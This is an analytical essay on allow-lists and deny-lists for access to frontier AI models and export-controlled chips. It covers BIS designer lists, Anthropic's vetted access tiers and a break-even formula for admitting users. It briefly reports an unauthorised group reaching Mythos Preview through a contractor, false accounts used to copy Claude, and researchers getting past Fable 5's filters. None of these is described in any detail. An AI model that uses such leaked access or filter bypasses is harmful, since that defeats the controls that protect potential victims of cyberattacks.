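Axios initially reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI agreed to the list two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, so it may have felt it had little choice. The White House's position also leaves excluded customers with no official government decision to appeal.

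### Chip designers and validated end-users

ArentFox Schiff distinguish two BIS categories of trusted chip designer. BIS names approved designers on a public list, while authorised designers qualify without being listed if they meet criteria, chiefly having their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries. The licence requirement that BIS imposed on foundries in November 2026 made both categories more important.

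The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* named about 30 approved designers in May 2025. Most were large American companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, but the list also included Taiwan's MediaTek and Germany's Infineon. To join, a company applies by email to the committee that also decides who goes on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.16 Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list* excludes companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The committee considers, among other things, an applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with other companies. A start-up can apply if it has credible plans to design chips.

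Authorised status partly serves designers who are waiting for approved status. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for applying for approved status to 31 December. Applicants can count as authorised for 180 days, so a designer that applies on the last day could be covered until about the end of June 2027. *§ 743.9 Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* requires foundries to report on chips they make for authorised designers, unless those designers are also approved. BIS thus admits authorised designers with less checking in return for more information afterwards.

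The validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007, is an allow-list of buyers. BIS names a foreign company, the items it can receive and the sites that can receive them, and exporters then need no separate licence for each shipment. The committee has 30 days to decide once its members have a complete application. It must agree unanimously to admit a company, but a majority can remove one. For the Entity List, a majority can add a company, but removing one requires unanimity. Under both lists, one department can therefore stop controls from being loosened but not from being tightened.

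BIS created a version of the programme for data centres in 2024 and attached security obligations to it in January 2025. National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule abolished that version but kept the general programme. This seems a missed opportunity, because the same rule made many foreign data centres depend on licences that BIS grants case by case. A list of operators with proven customer checks could have spared BIS and the operators much of that work. However, BIS kept the idea of preapproval in its rule on the United Arab Emirates.

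### Who got in, and who was left out

The security of an allow-list depends on the people with access to the listed systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly didn't use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, said that thousands of people across the admitted companies probably had access and that a longer list makes a leak more likely.

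Arithmetic supports Lindner. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users in its higher tiers are a sensible response because they limit how many people could leak access as the number of organisations grows.

The early list also omitted some obvious defenders. Axios reported in April that CISA, the American agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, lacked access while the National Security Agency was using the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, which may have contributed. It got access about two months later, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the White House had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

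The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access. Anthropic was ready to give it access at the start of June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but talks over the terms and the US export order delayed this by three months. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1, which Britain's AI Security Institute also lacked. The European Commission is now planning its own system of structured access, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

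Small organisations often lack the staff or certificates to apply for access. Anthropic has offered American state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in usage credits, according to StateScoop, but this doesn't necessarily help with the paperwork. Anthropic's "managed service" approval is more promising because it lets a vetted security firm use the model on a client's behalf and hand over only the finished work. A rural hospital could therefore benefit without joining the list.

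### Power over the list

An allow-list's main advantage is that everyone knows whom it covers, and the provider can prepare it before an emergency. Anthropic's tiers already connect verified organisations to particular accounts, so an order could tell Anthropic to suspend everyone outside the Specialized Access tier without having to look up anyone's nationality. But preparing a list helps only if officials use it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the June order cut off Glasswing's vetted partners along with everyone else, which frustrated the security industry.

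Whoever controls the list can also favour friends. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, now runs on that model. Anthropic therefore decides whether competing security vendors can use the model behind its own product. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

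Governments can also favour some companies over others. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call the American arrangements an informal licensing regime, and warn that officials could discriminate between companies without published criteria or an appeal. This criticism applies to the GPT-5.6 list. Anthropic's October scheme partly addresses it by publishing what applicants must show, but applicants can only reapply and have no independent appeal.

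Entrenchment is harder to fix with better procedures. A security company that gets a model six months before its rivals can find more flaws and win customers from them, and may keep those customers after the rivals gain access. A foundry has a reason to prefer an approved chip designer, because the designer's orders require less paperwork. Short-lived lists do less damage. The 13 days of early access to GPT-5.6 probably gave nobody a lasting lead.

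Members can also lose their place on the list. In 2025 BIS withdrew validated end-user status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix on 120 days' notice, though it later gave them annual licences. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Providers ban ordinary customers too, so this risk is not unique to allow-lists. But a member may have built its security work around a model with no equal substitute, so it has a stronger claim to notice and reasons unless it has misused its access.

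### When each list makes fewer costly errors

The choice depends on how harmful a wrongly admitted user could be compared with what a wrongly excluded one would lose. Call the harm *H*, the loss *B* and the chance that an unidentified applicant is dangerous *q*. Letting the applicant in is better on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*, or *q* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

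Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmless customer gains $500 a year from an ordinary model and a dangerous one does $50,000 of damage with it. The provider should admit unidentified customers as long as fewer than about 1 in 100 are dangerous. If the gain from a security model without filters is $50,000 and the damage is $500 million, the limit falls to about 1 in 10,000. Few providers could be confident that so few of their unidentified customers are dangerous.

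A quick review greatly reduces what an allow-list costs harmless firms. If the provider takes two weeks to admit such a firm, the firm loses about $1,900 instead of the full $50,000. A review that reliably caught dangerous applicants would then be worth the wait even if only 1 applicant in 260,000 were dangerous. Real reviews miss some attackers and reject some honest firms, but faster decisions would still help most applicants more than relaxed criteria would.

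An allow-list works best when legitimate users are fairly few and already have records that a reviewer can check, as chip designers and power companies do. It also suits resources that nobody can take back, such as model weights.

A deny-list works better for products with millions of ordinary users, because each would lose a little if excluded and would cost something to vet. But it works only if its targets can't easily change their names, as is true of a large bank. The operators who used false accounts to copy Claude could open new ones. With a hosted model, the provider can sometimes notice such behaviour and close the accounts before they do much harm, so letting in the wrong user at first is more tolerable.

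Anthropic now uses both approaches for a single model. The public gets the filtered version, Fable 5.2, while only vetted users get Mythos 5.2. A harmless firm that fails the vetting can still use Fable for most of its work, so a wrongful rejection hurts it much less than a complete ban would. The arrangement still depends on the filters, and Amazon's researchers found a way past those on Fable 5 within days of its release.
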